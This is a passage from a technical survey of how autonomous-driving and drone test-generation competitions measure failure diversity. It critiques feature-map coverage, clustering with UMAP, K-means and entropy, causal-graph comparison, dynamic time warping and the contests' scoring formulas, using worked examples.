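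For BeamNG.AI, coverage follows the number of failures less closely. WOGAN gained 12% less coverage per failure than CRAG, which suggests that its failures were somewhat more repetitive. But on both agents, the six tools rank in exactly the same order by coverage as by number of failures. Biagiola and colleagues took the similarity between the two measures as a sign that the tools had found quite diverse failures. It could equally mean that the map's cells were so small that similar failures fell into different ones.

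An additional entrant could have changed the 2023 ranking. WOGAN earned most of its points on BeamNG.AI, whereas EvoMBT earned about a third of its points on Dave-2. If a seventh tool had increased the number of cells filled for BeamNG.AI by more than half, without adding any for Dave-2, EvoMBT would have finished ahead of WOGAN.

### How many cells to use

If failures fall into the cells at random, with every cell equally likely, the expected number of filled cells is K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ) for n failures and K cells:

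| Failures in a run | Filled out of 25 | Filled out of 100 | Filled out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 20.1 | 33.1 | 39.9 |
| 300 | 25.0 | 95.1 | 295.6 |

Coverage is most useful when the number of failures is roughly comparable to the number of cells. With far fewer failures than cells, it is just a count of failures. Every reasonably varied tool fills nearly the whole map when there are far more, so coverage can no longer distinguish between tools. Real failures are not spread evenly, so a tool that fills far fewer cells than the table predicts is either finding similar failures repeatedly or unable to reach the other cells.

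Even 100 cells can be too many for coverage to show more than the number of failures. For Dave-2 in 2022, AmbieGen averaged 15.3 failures, FreneticV 11.1 and WOGAN 3.1, according to Peltomäki and colleagues. Dividing each tool's coverage by its failures gives 0.015 for all three, so coverage on the smaller map was no more informative than a count. The same map did separate coverage from count for BeamNG.AI, where the tools found many more failures. The large map can separate them too. In 2024, OptAngle found by far the most failures for BeamNG.AI but had the lowest coverage, according to Biagiola and Klikovits.

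Adding features quickly increases the number of cells and also splits up near-copies of the same failure. Near-copies that straddle a cell boundary on every axis can fall into four cells on a map with two features and 16 on a map with four. If six such copies land in these cells at random, they fill an average of 3.3 cells with two features and 5.1 with four. On Dave-2 in 2023, 5.1 cells per run would have taken second place, ahead of RIGAA with 4.2.

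The organisers apparently did not find the choice of grid obvious either. In their code repository, se2p's *tool-competition-av* (2020), they announced a map of 25 × 25 cells for 2022, more than six times as many cells as they eventually used. WOGAN had many more failures per cell than AmbieGen, so it would probably have benefited more from smaller cells.

In *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) recommend more than 25 intervals per feature as a rule of thumb. They want a map that separates failures from correct behaviour, and small cells help with that. A diversity score needs larger cells, so that near-copies fall in the same cell. Four features with 25 intervals each would give 390,625 cells.

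Simulations of the same road can vary, so an evaluator can find a sensible cell size by replaying a few failing roads about ten times each. If the replays of one road spread over many cells, the cells are too small, because one test counts as several kinds of failure. The evaluator should then check whether the tools rank the same with half as many intervals and with twice as many, and whether this ranking differs from the ranking by failure count.

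Dividing each of four features into three intervals gives 81 cells, about as many as in 2022. Another option is to draw a separate 100-cell map for each of the six pairs of features. Developers can then see where the failures are, which is the main advantage of a map over a distance and is impossible with a four-dimensional grid.

### How to choose the features

A feature is useful if people can recognise it and a program can measure it. For DeepHyperion, four researchers examined 40 random roads, two to each road. They named any property that seemed relevant and rated it on a five-point scale. They settled on smoothness (how gentle the turns are), complexity (how many turns there are) and orientation (how many directions the road takes).

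The two ratings of a road differed by at most one point in 96% of cases for smoothness, 88% for complexity and 90% for orientation. Ratings picked at random from five points would agree this closely 52% of the time. The researchers then rated another 400 roads and compared the ratings with formulas that a program can calculate:

| Property | Formula | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | maximum curvature | −0.60 |
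| Complexity | number of turns of more than 5 degrees | 0.63 |
| Orientation | direction coverage | 0.66 |

The correlation for curvature is negative because a sharper bend makes a road less smooth. In a parallel study of handwritten digits, the researchers used the same procedure and dropped the formula for smoothness because its correlation with the ratings was only 0.05.

This is better evidence than most diversity measures have, but it is limited. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for 44% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.60 for 36%. The researchers rated whole roads, whereas the contests apply the formulas to 60-metre segments. Steering spread and mean lateral position came from an earlier study of driving quality and did not go through this procedure. No one tested whether failures in different cells have different causes.

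The formula used to measure a property also matters. The first version of DeepHyperion measured smoothness by the smallest radius instead of the largest curvature. The two numbers contain the same information, but dividing them into equal intervals groups bends very differently. With ten intervals from 0 to 600 metres, bends with radii of 15 and 30 metres share an interval, while bends of 300 and 500 metres are three intervals apart. With ten intervals of curvature from 0 to 0.07, the two sharp bends are five intervals apart and the two gentle ones share an interval. Zohdinasab and colleagues switched to curvature because gentle bends, which rarely trouble a driving agent, took up too much of the radius range.

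The choice of features can change the result more than the choice of tool. Across five pairs of features, the average number of cells in which DeepHyperion found failures ranged from about 10 to 53, although its total number of failures varied far less. The two driving features produced the highest number of cells. When a paper reports only one pair, readers cannot tell whether it was chosen before or after seeing the results.

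Steering spread and lateral position are useful together because neither alone shows which tests fail. In DeepHyperion's maps, tests with the same steering spread failed at some lateral positions but not at others.

Once teams know the features, they can design their tools to fill more cells. In 2022, Peltomäki and colleagues assumed that rotating a road would not affect its diversity, so all of WOGAN's roads started by heading north. They report that this assumption was wrong. By the published definition, rotation should have a small effect on direction coverage. For example, a road that turns from 0 to 15 degrees covers two direction sectors, while the same road rotated by 8 degrees covers three. *WOGAN at the SBFT 2023 Tool Competition* (2023) describes the next version, which rotates roads to make its tests more diverse. But on a flat, empty field, BeamNG.AI faces the same task whichever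 way the road points, so a rotated copy can fill a new cell without showing a developer anything new.

Choosing features by hand also requires experts, and the map cannot distinguish failures by any property the experts overlooked. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella extract features automatically in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*. This saves work, but developers still need to understand the extracted features to read the map.

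### Distances and failure rates on the map

Coverage counts the filled cells but does not measure how far apart they are. On a 10 × 10 map, five cells in a row give the same coverage as the four corners and a cell near the middle. The average distance between two cells, counted in steps along the axes, is 2 for the row and 10.8 for the scattered cells. The DeepHyperion studies therefore report the sparseness of the filled cells as well as their number. Sparseness counts each filled cell once, so duplicates within a cell do not change it.

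However, sparseness is misleading without the number of cells. In the later study, DeepJanus had higher sparseness than the improved version of DeepHyperion for two of the three pairs of features. Zohdinasab and colleagues attribute this to DeepJanus reporting only a few failing cells, which happened to lie far apart.

A filled cell also does not show how often the system fails there, because one failure in 50 tests fills a cell just as nine in ten do. Zohdinasab and colleagues address this with a second map showing the share of tests in each cell that failed. They mark a cell as reliably failing if the share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. With a 95% interval, eight failures in eight tests meet this standard, but seven in seven do not. A developer can start with the marked cells, where a few simulations are enough to check whether a repair has worked.

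## Grouping failures by cluster and by cause

A feature map's cell boundaries do not depend on the failures, so a boundary can separate two nearly identical failures. Clustering instead groups failures by how similar they are to one another. Biagiola and Klikovits added a clustering measure to the 2024 road contest alongside the feature map. However, developers repair faults, and one fault can cause failures that look different and so end up in different clusters.

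### From failures to clusters

The organisers described each failure by the four features of the 2023 map. For each driving agent, they pooled the failures from all runs of all tools.

They first used UMAP to reduce the four numbers to two. UMAP links each failure to its nearest neighbours in the original four dimensions, then arranges all the failures on a flat map so that linked ones stay close together. The two new coordinates have no meaning of their own, and distances between far-apart groups are unreliable.

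K-means then divides the map into K clusters. It starts with K centres, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its failures, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

The organisers chose K, the number of clusters, using the silhouette score. For one failure, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the failures in the nearest other cluster. The failure's score is (b − a)/max(a, b). A score near 1 means the failure fits its cluster well, and a score near 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters. The score for a whole clustering is the average over all failures.

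For example, four failures at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line have an average silhouette score of 0.90 when grouped into two clusters, {0, 1} and {10, 11}. Splitting the first pair gives three clusters and lowers the average to 0.45, because a failure alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. K = 2 therefore scores higher than K = 3.

Biagiola and Klikovits used UMAP to get better clustering scores, following *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021). That study described each image by 514 features, and clustering algorithms struggle to find dense groups in so many dimensions. Biagiola and Klikovits had only four features, so they had much less need for UMAP. UMAP also tends to pull neighbouring points into compact clusters, so a high silhouette score on the two-dimensional map does not prove that the clusters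 are distinct in the original features. An evaluator can check this by also calculating the score on the four features.

The features need a common scale before clustering. Steering spread can reach the hundreds, while maximum curvature stays below about 0.07. Without scaling, a trivial difference in steering would outweigh the difference between a straight road and the sharpest bend.

K-means also works best with compact, rounded groups and may split a long, curved band of failures into several clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead used HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of any shape and leaves outliers unassigned. To compute a diversity score, the evaluator then has to decide whether each outlier is noise or a rare kind of failure.

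### Cluster coverage and entropy

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, defined the two measures that the contest used. Coverage is the share of the K clusters in which a tool found at least one failure. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the tool's failures are spread over all K clusters:

entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂ K

Here pⱼ is the share of the tool's failures in cluster j, and empty clusters add nothing. The result is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if the failures are spread evenly across all the clusters.

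The contest combined these measures with FM, the relative coverage of the feature map:

Div = 0.5 × FM + 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × entropy

With four clusters, the clustering measures can add up to 0.5 points to Div:

| Failures in the four clusters | Coverage | Entropy | Points towards Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
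| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Coverage is the same for the first two tools, but entropy differs because nearly all of the second tool's failures are of one kind. Both measures give the same value whether a tool finds one failure in each of two clusters or fifty in each, so an evaluator should report the failure count too.

Entropy can also penalise a tool for continuing to search. A tool that stops after finding one failure in each of four clusters has an entropy of 1. If it then finds 96 more failures in one of those clusters, its entropy falls to 0.12, although it still covers all four. A driving system may have one common weakness and three rare ones, in which case a representative sample of its failures will be uneven.

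The contest's formula divides entropy by log₂ K, but not all papers seem to do so. In the SimFusion experiments, the surrogate method had an entropy of 91% with a coverage of 11%, which is hardly possible under that formula. Dividing by the maximum entropy for only the clusters that the method reached would explain the result.

### The results of the 2024 contest

Biagiola and Klikovits ran each of the three tools six times on each agent, for three hours per run. OptAngle, the new tool, describes a road by the angles between segments of fixed length and is designed to generate tests that are diverse as well as valid and likely to fail.

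| Agent and tool | Failures per run | FM | Coverage | Entropy | Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI: AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| BeamNG.AI: CRAG | 41.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| BeamNG.AI: OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Dave-2: CRAG | 16.8 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Dave-2: AmbieGenVAE | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Dave-2: OptAngle | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

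On BeamNG.AI, OptAngle found more than three times as many failures as either of the other two tools but came last on every diversity measure. It had about six times as many failures per filled cluster as AmbieGenVAE. This is good evidence that its failures were repetitive, because finding more failures normally makes it easier to fill more clusters.

CRAG and AmbieGenVAE scored almost the same on BeamNG.AI, and a gap of 0.01 over six runs doesn't show which is better. CRAG won the contest because of its large lead on Dave-2. Averaged over both agents, CRAG scored 0.41, AmbieGenVAE 0.24 and OptAngle 0.13. The ranking would have been the same with the feature map alone or with either clustering measure alone, so the ranking doesn't depend on the weights in Div.

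Div's weights are still a misleading guide to how much each component contributes to the score. The feature map has half the total weight, but its values were so small that it supplied only about a fifth of AmbieGenVAE's score on BeamNG.AI. Entropy has half the feature map's weight but supplied more than half of the score.

The competition report does not give the number of clusters, K, but the reported averages put bounds on it. A tool that reaches a share C of the clusters can have an entropy of at most log₂(CK)/log₂ K. On BeamNG.AI, AmbieGenVAE had a coverage of 0.26 and an entropy of 0.70, which is possible only with at least 78 clusters, allowing for rounding. On Dave-2, it averaged 2.3 failures per run and covered 35% of the clusters. Each failure can cover only one cluster, so there were at most six clusters.

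Coverage therefore measured something quite different on the two agents. There were at least 78 clusters on BeamNG.AI, so CRAG's 41 failures there could not have covered much more than half of them, however varied they were. On Dave-2, a single failure gave a coverage of at least 0.17. OptAngle averaged only 0.13 there, so some of its runs must have found no failures.

CRAG's lead in coverage on Dave-2 may also come mostly from its higher failure count. If each failure were equally likely to fall into any of four clusters, a tool with 17 failures would have an expected coverage of 0.99 and a tool with two failures 0.44, even though both tools' failures follow the same distribution. The published figures were 0.96 and 0.35, so on Dave-2 cluster coverage adds little information beyond the failure count, as with the feature maps of earlier years.

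*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses the same two measures but first draws a random sample of the same size from each tool's failures. For Dave-2 in 2024, this would have left about two failures per tool, too few for a useful comparison. For BeamNG.AI, it could only have lowered OptAngle's expected coverage, so OptAngle would still have come last on coverage.

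### Is a cluster a fault?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether failures in one cluster share a cause. They clustered images that a neural network had misclassified, then retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster. If the failures in that cluster share a cause, the retrained network should do better on the remaining 15% than on other clusters.

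They did this for the ten largest clusters of each of two networks. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

The clusters partly reflected the causes of the failures, but they did not match faults one to one. About a third of the held-out images were still misclassified, and many images in other clusters were now classified correctly too. Some of that improvement may have come from the additional training itself, whose effect the experiment did not measure separately. The clustering features also included each image's true and predicted class, so images with the same kind of misclassification were already likely to share a cluster.

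The 2024 contest did not test its clusters in this way. For Dave-2, a tester could retrain the network on examples of good driving on the roads in one cluster, then check whether it still fails on roads in the other clusters. BeamNG.AI is a rule-based program, so a developer could fix the cause of one failure and rerun the other failing tests. If that fix eliminates failures in five clusters, the clusters do not represent five separate faults.

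Without such a test, calling clusters "unique failures" can be misleading. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) count each cluster of trajectories as a distinct failure type. They report that their tool found up to 83% more unique failures than its predecessor when testing a self-driving car. This shows that the tool made the car fail along more varied paths, but not that it exposed 83% more faults.

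### Comparing causal links: Causal-Fuzzer

Tests in traffic reveal more about the causes of failures than tests on an empty road, because other vehicles affect what the car does. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the same manoeuvre can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A lane change, for example, is harmless if the other lane is free. Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, therefore compares failures by the links between the surroundings, the car's actions and the violation.

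The tool divides the area within 50 metres of the car into 32 zones, using eight sectors and four rings. At each moment of a simulation, it records an on/off value for each zone to show whether it contains another vehicle. It uses five more on/off values to record whether the car is speeding up, slowing down, turning left, turning right or holding its course, and two to record whether the car or another vehicle has caused a collision.

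Causal-Fuzzer then fits a model called LiNGAM to the recording. LiNGAM treats each value as a weighted sum of the values that influence it, plus random noise, and infers the direction of each influence from the pattern of the noise. Every nonzero weight becomes a link in a causal graph. In one crash, the graph linked the collision to a vehicle at the front right, another at the rear right, and the car's own acceleration. Two failures count as different if their graphs have different combinations of links to the violation.

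Tang and colleagues tested Apollo in four traffic situations, with two ten-hour runs per method in each. AV-Fuzzer and DoppelTest are earlier search tools.

| Method | Violations, lane following | Causal combinations, lane following | Violations, average of four situations | Causal combinations, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 7 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 39.5 | 7 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest | 77 | 7 | 42.4 | 5.5 |
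| Causal-Fuzzer | 110 | 11 | 98.4 | 12.9 |

In lane following, DoppelTest found eleven times as many violations as random testing but no more causal combinations. Counting only violations would therefore make DoppelTest look far better than random testing.

Causal-Fuzzer's gain in combinations is 134% over DoppelTest and about 91% over AV-Fuzzer. The paper gives 134% as the gain over the best baseline, but AV-Fuzzer did better than DoppelTest on this measure. The 91% gain is still large, but it is based on only two runs per situation.

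Causal-Fuzzer's search also rewards the kind of novelty that the evaluation counts. Without that feedback it still found 11.0 combinations, so the reward does not explain most of its lead. Causal-Fuzzer more often changes the vehicles with the strongest estimated influence on the car, and making random changes instead reduced the number of combinations to 7.9.

The combinations are not proven causes. LiNGAM assumes that influences add up and that the noise is continuous, which does not suit on/off values. A crash takes up only the last moments of a recording, so there is little data for inferring its causes. The zones also have borders, as the cells of a feature map do. Vehicles 12 and 13 metres away are in different rings, so two nearly identical crashes may produce different links.

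The graph also describes the traffic and the car's actions, but not the software. If the car accelerates into a gap that is too small, the graph can be the same whether the perception module missed a vehicle or the planner misjudged that vehicle's speed.

### Tracing failures to defects

A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the scenario again. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that narrows down causes by rerunning a scenario with different physical and software settings. For the earlier crash, a tester could remove the vehicle at the rear right and see whether the car still crashes.

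One rerun is not enough if the scenario is flaky. If the unchanged scenario crashes half the time, a change that has no effect will still give one crash-free run 50% of the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time.

*DriveFuzz* (2022) reports failures by the bug that caused them. Its developers replayed the recorded simulations and followed the data from one component to the next, checking, for example, whether the sensors had read the surroundings correctly. They traced the failures to 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in a driving program called Behavior Agent and three in the CARLA simulator. If failures were grouped by cluster instead, those caused by the three simulator bugs could have counted as new kinds of driving failure found by a search tool.

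Counting failures by root cause is the most useful approach for developers, but it takes expert work and access to the software. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, researchers sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes. But a neural network such as Dave-2 has no faulty line of code to find, so grouping similar failures may be the best available substitute.

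*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between clusters and full debugging. It records a pattern for each failure, with four parts: the road users and objects involved, how they interact, the visible failure, and the conditions that a new version of the scenario must keep. A pattern might describe a vehicle that partly blocks the route while the car neither slows down nor plans a new path. Two collisions with different patterns belong to different groups, even though an oracle records both as collisions.

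A language model uses the pattern to propose variations of the scenario, which then run in simulation. In one case, a model given only the type of failure turned a collision into a red-light violation, while the model given the pattern kept the original conflict. Across all cases, the patterns raised the share of variations that clearly kept the original cause by 6.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). When borderline variations were also counted, the gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). Cao and colleagues used manual review to decide whether the cause was the same, so the method does not yet group failures automatically.

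### How much the result depends on the measure

Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies that use generative models to test driving software. Their table of diversity measures lists 20, taken from 18 of the studies:

| Group | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 | share of a network's neurons that the tests activate |
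| Counts of distinct items | 6 | number of clusters or of distinct failures |
| Variation | 11 | spread of the vehicles' final positions |

Sixteen of the measures appear in only one study, and none appears in more than two. Readers can therefore rarely compare the diversity figures in two papers, and developers of a new tool have many measures to choose from.

The choice of features alone can reverse a ranking. Biagiola and Tonella tested a car that a learned controller drives around a track, and clustered its failures twice, once by the shape of the track and once by the path of the car. The table shows two versions of their tool:

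| Search | Failures per run | Track shapes: coverage, entropy | Car's path: coverage, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 42 | 100%, 98% | 70%, 13% |
| Hill climbing | 11 | 100%, 84% | 100%, 87% |

The genetic algorithm's failing tracks were the more evenly spread, so an evaluation based only on track shapes would have ranked it first for diversity, even though most of its failures followed similar paths. Paths are also an imperfect description of failures because the recorded path includes the car's position on the map. The same failure in the same kind of bend can look different if the bend is somewhere else.

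The rule for choosing K can matter just as much. Biagiola and Tonella, like Bartlett and colleagues, accept a larger K only if it improves the best silhouette score so far by at least 20%, to avoid reacting to random fluctuations. Suppose two clusters score 0.50 and nine score 0.59. K stays at two, because nine clusters would need a score of at least 0.60. If they scored 0.61, K would be nine, and a tool that had covered both of the original clusters might cover only two of the nine. A 0.02 change in the silhouette score would then lower the tool's coverage from 1 to 0.22.

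UMAP and K-means use randomness, so the clusters can also change with the seed. Biagiola and Tonella ran the clustering ten times and averaged the results. An average can hide changes in the tools' ranking between runs, so it helps to report how often each tool came first.

An evaluator can also check whether the same failures stay together under different seeds. Suppose one seed gives the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}, and another gives {A, B, C} and {D}. Four pairs share a cluster under at least one seed, but only the pair A and B does under both, so the agreement is one in four. Agreement this low means that the clusters depend mostly on the seed.

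As with the cells of a feature map, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with half and twice as many clusters, and with each feature left out in turn. If the winner changes, the comparison is undecided.

Stable clusters can still be wrong, because a bad choice of features may produce the same bad groups every time. When Humeniuk and colleagues grouped Dynasto's crashes by the order of events, they addressed this by sorting about 100 scenarios into seven groups by hand and adjusting the clustering until it matched those groups. They later watched videos of the crashes in the resulting clusters. For a fair comparison of tools, the people who label the scenarios should not know which tool found them, and some labelled scenarios should be kept aside to test the final clustering.

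## How the drone competitions score a test suite

In the drone contests, a test suite is the list of obstacle layouts that a tool submits as failures. The organisers fly some of these layouts again, give points for how close the drone comes to an obstacle, and also consider how much the tests differ. In 2024 they combined everything into one score, but since 2025 they have scored failures and diversity separately. Leaving out one term of the 2024 formula would have changed the winner.

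### Points for a single test

In 2024, each tool could run up to 200 simulations on each of six missions, according to Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues. The seven tools submitted 1,927 tests in total. The organisers drew up to 20 tests at random from each suite and flew each valid test five times, so they evaluated about a third of the tests submitted.

A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, which includes crashes. It earns 2 points if the smallest distance is between 0.25 and 1 metre, 1 point if it is between 1 and 1.5 metres, and nothing above that. The organisers average the points over the five flights and calculate

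test score = 10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × average flight time)

Suppose five flights past two boxes come within 0.2, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres. They earn 5, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points, an average of 1.6. If the flights take four minutes on average, the test scores 16/(4 × 4) = 1.

Averaging the five distances first would give 1.18 metres, which earns only one point. Because each flight instead gets its points first, a test with one crash and four safe flights earns as much as one in which the drone always passes at 1.2 metres.

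Rare crashes therefore count, but the score depends more on luck. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a layout on which the drone crashed in 25% of flights and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. At that crash rate, five flights would all avoid a crash 24% of the time, and three flights would do so 42% of the time.

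### Fewer boxes and shorter flights score more

Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues use the number of obstacles and the flight time to estimate how complex a test is. The table shows the points divided by the square of the number of boxes, which is enough to compare tests with equal flight times.

| Smallest distance | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes | Four boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.25 m | 5.00 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
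| 0.25 to 1 m | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A near miss at 0.9 metres with two boxes scores nearly as much as a crash with three. With one box, even a miss at 1.4 metres scores more than a crash with three or four. A tool that causes crashes with three boxes needs 2.25 times as many crashes to match the score of a tool that causes them with two.

The organisers point out that simple layouts with two boxes are more realistic and easier to set up in the real world. But the penalty for extra boxes is so steep that a high score may come from either dangerous flights or sparse layouts, and a reader can't tell which from the score.

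Dividing by flight time favours tests that are quick to rerun. It also halves a test's score if the drone hesitates in front of the boxes and takes eight minutes instead of four, even though hesitation is often a sign of trouble.

The organisers' formula does not give the unit of time, but it must be minutes. DeepHyperion-UAV scored 7.74 on one mission (CS4) with ten tests of two boxes each. If the unit were seconds, the flights would have averaged at most 16 seconds, even if every one had ended in a crash. The drone could have covered only 48 metres in that time at the top speed Shrinah and Eder assume, 3 metres per second. If the unit is minutes, four-minute flights averaging 1.2 points give the same score.

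Shrinah and colleagues also state the time in minutes. They used the public simulation records to recalculate the scores on three missions, and their results match the official ones. The organisers published the test suites and scoring details as *SBFT 2024 UAV Test Case Generation Competition* (2024), so other researchers can repeat the check.

### Credit for tests that nobody flew again

In suites with more than 20 tests, each additional test received half the average score of the evaluated ones. The organisers chose half because larger suites are more likely to contain similar or weaker tests. A suite of 100 tests therefore counted as 20 + 80/2 = 60 tests.

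TUMB submitted 151 tests for the mission CS6. The organisers evaluated a sample of 20, which counted in full, and the other 131 counted half each. More than three-quarters of TUMB's score of 15.32 therefore came from tests that the organisers never flew. CAMBA submitted 102 tests and scored 12.92. If only the sampled tests had counted, CAMBA would have beaten TUMB by 4.2 to 3.6, assuming that all the sampled tests were valid.

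### Finding near-identical flights with dynamic time warping

The organisers also lowered a suite's score if its evaluated tests produced almost the same flight. A drone that pauses briefly is behind for the rest of the flight, so a second-by-second comparison can show a large difference between two flights along the same path. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for such delays by matching the points of two paths in order while letting one point match several on the other path. The DTW distance is the smallest total distance between matched points that any such matching can achieve.

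For example, these are the sideways positions of three drones in metres, recorded once per second:

- **Drone A:** 0, 1, 3, 1, 0
- **Drone B:** 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0
- **Drone C:** 0, −1, −3, −1, 0

Drone B waits one second and then flies the same trajectory as drone A. DTW matches A's first point with both of B's initial zeros, and the remaining points agree, so the distance is 0. Drone C passes the obstacle on the other side, and even the best matching with A gives a distance of 10.

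A program calculates this by filling in a table, as for the edit distance between two strings. Let D(i, j) be the smallest total for the first i points of one path and the first j points of the other. Then D(i, j) is the distance between point i of the first path and point j of the second, plus the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1).

Shrinah and colleagues treat two tests as similar if their DTW distance is below 75, a threshold they chose to match the 2024 records. Because the distance is a sum, recording twice as many points per second roughly doubles it. The threshold therefore makes sense only at the same sampling rate.

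The organisers compared tests using the average path of each test's five flights. If the drone passes a box on the left in some flights and on the right in others, the average path may run through the box, where no drone flew. Comparing individual flights would avoid this but would take more computation.

The final suite score was

suite score = (sum of the test scores + credit for the remaining tests) × (1 − similar tests / evaluated tests)

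The formula does not specify which tests count as similar. Suppose a suite contains only the 20 evaluated tests, which form ten pairs of near-duplicates with equal scores. If both tests in each pair count as similar, the suite scores zero despite containing ten different failures. If only one does, the suite scores the same as it would without the ten copies. The second rule is better for a new evaluation because it removes the benefit of adding copies but still gives credit for the original failures.

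### The 2024 ranking

The official ranking orders tools by their total score over the six missions. The last column of the table is recalculated from the published scores, without the credit for tests the organisers did not evaluate. This recalculation again assumes that all sampled tests were valid.

| Tool | Boxes per test | Tests handed in | Official score | Score without the extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
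| WOGAN-UAV | 3 | 414 | 53.69 | 25.2 |
| TUMB | 1 to 4 | 707 | 52.00 | 14.0 |
| CAMBA | 2 | 234 | 41.11 | 27.1 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | 2 | 83 | 21.31 | 19.9 |
| AmbieGen | 1 to 4 | 358 | 18.47 | 8.2 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 2 | 43 | 9.67 | 9.7 |
| TAIiST | 2 to 4 | 88 | 5.81 | 5.4 |

Without the extra credit, CAMBA would have won and TUMB would have dropped from second place to fourth. This does not make CAMBA the better tool, because TUMB's submission had three times as many tests, and some credit for that is reasonable if the tests really fail. The organisers could have found out whether they do only by flying more of them.

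The choice of missions also affects the scores. On CS2, CS4 and CS5, the three missions that all later editions kept, WOGAN-UAV scored 23.30, CAMBA 15.00, DeepHyperion-UAV 10.04 and TUMB 9.97. TUMB earned four-fifths of its points on the other three missions.

The official results include only one suite per tool and mission, so they do not show how much a tool's score would vary between runs. WOGAN-UAV's 1.69-point lead over TUMB is therefore weak evidence that it is the better tool.

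### Separate scores for failures and diversity

MazraehKhatiri explains that in 2025, when each test was limited to three boxes, the organisers evaluated at most 20 tests per suite. Shrinah and colleagues add that each tool chose its own 20, that further tests earned no points, and that the organisers ran each chosen test three times. The budget fell from 200 to 100 simulations per mission.

The *failure score* is based on the same test scores as in 2024. The *diversity score* compares the layouts instead of the flights. The similarity of two tests is the ground area covered by boxes in both tests, divided by the area covered by boxes in at least one of them. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity.

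For example, two layouts each have two boxes of 20 m². If one box is in the same place in both layouts and the others do not overlap, the shared area is 20 m² and together the layouts cover 60 m², so the similarity is 1/3. When boxes are thin, very small changes can lower the similarity. Moving a 2-metre-wide box sideways by 2 metres removes all overlap with its original position, although the drone may fly almost the same path.

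The published formula is unclear about how to average the similarities. Shrinah and colleagues divide the sum of the similarities by the number of tests. But 20 tests form 190 pairs, so 20 identical tests would score 1 − 190/20 = −8.5. Dividing by the number of pairs gives identical tests a score of 0, which makes more sense. It also fits Surrealist's diversity scores of about 0.2. These would mean an average overlap of 80%, which is plausible because Surrealist changes one layout a little at a time.

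The organisers ranked the tools on each mission and combined the ranks, with lower values being better:

overall rank = 0.75 × failure rank + 0.25 × diversity rank

Two tools competed at SBFT and three at ICST, according to *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 – UAV Testing Track* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025) and their report on the ICST contest. Shrinah and Bennett give the combined results for three missions. A *confirmed failure* is a test whose smallest distance, averaged over the repeated flights, is below 1.5 metres.

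| Tool | Tests handed in | Confirmed failures / tests evaluated | Total failure score | Sum of failure ranks | Sum of diversity ranks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 114 | 24 / 57 | 17.26 | 5 | 11 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 116 | 20 / 60 | 13.04 | 7 | 10 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 17 | 2 / 17 | 1.95 | 13 | 4 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 216 | 40 / 60 | 4.52 | 11 | 15 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 70 | 15 / 38 | 6.21 | 10 | 18 | 12.00 |
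| OptObstacles | 12 | 1 / 12 | 0.44 | 16 | 5 | 13.25 |

Pseudo-Random won because it scored well on failures in all three missions. Shrinah and colleagues later calculated its failure score on CS2 as 6.54, while the slides give 5.25, but it ranks second on that mission with either score.

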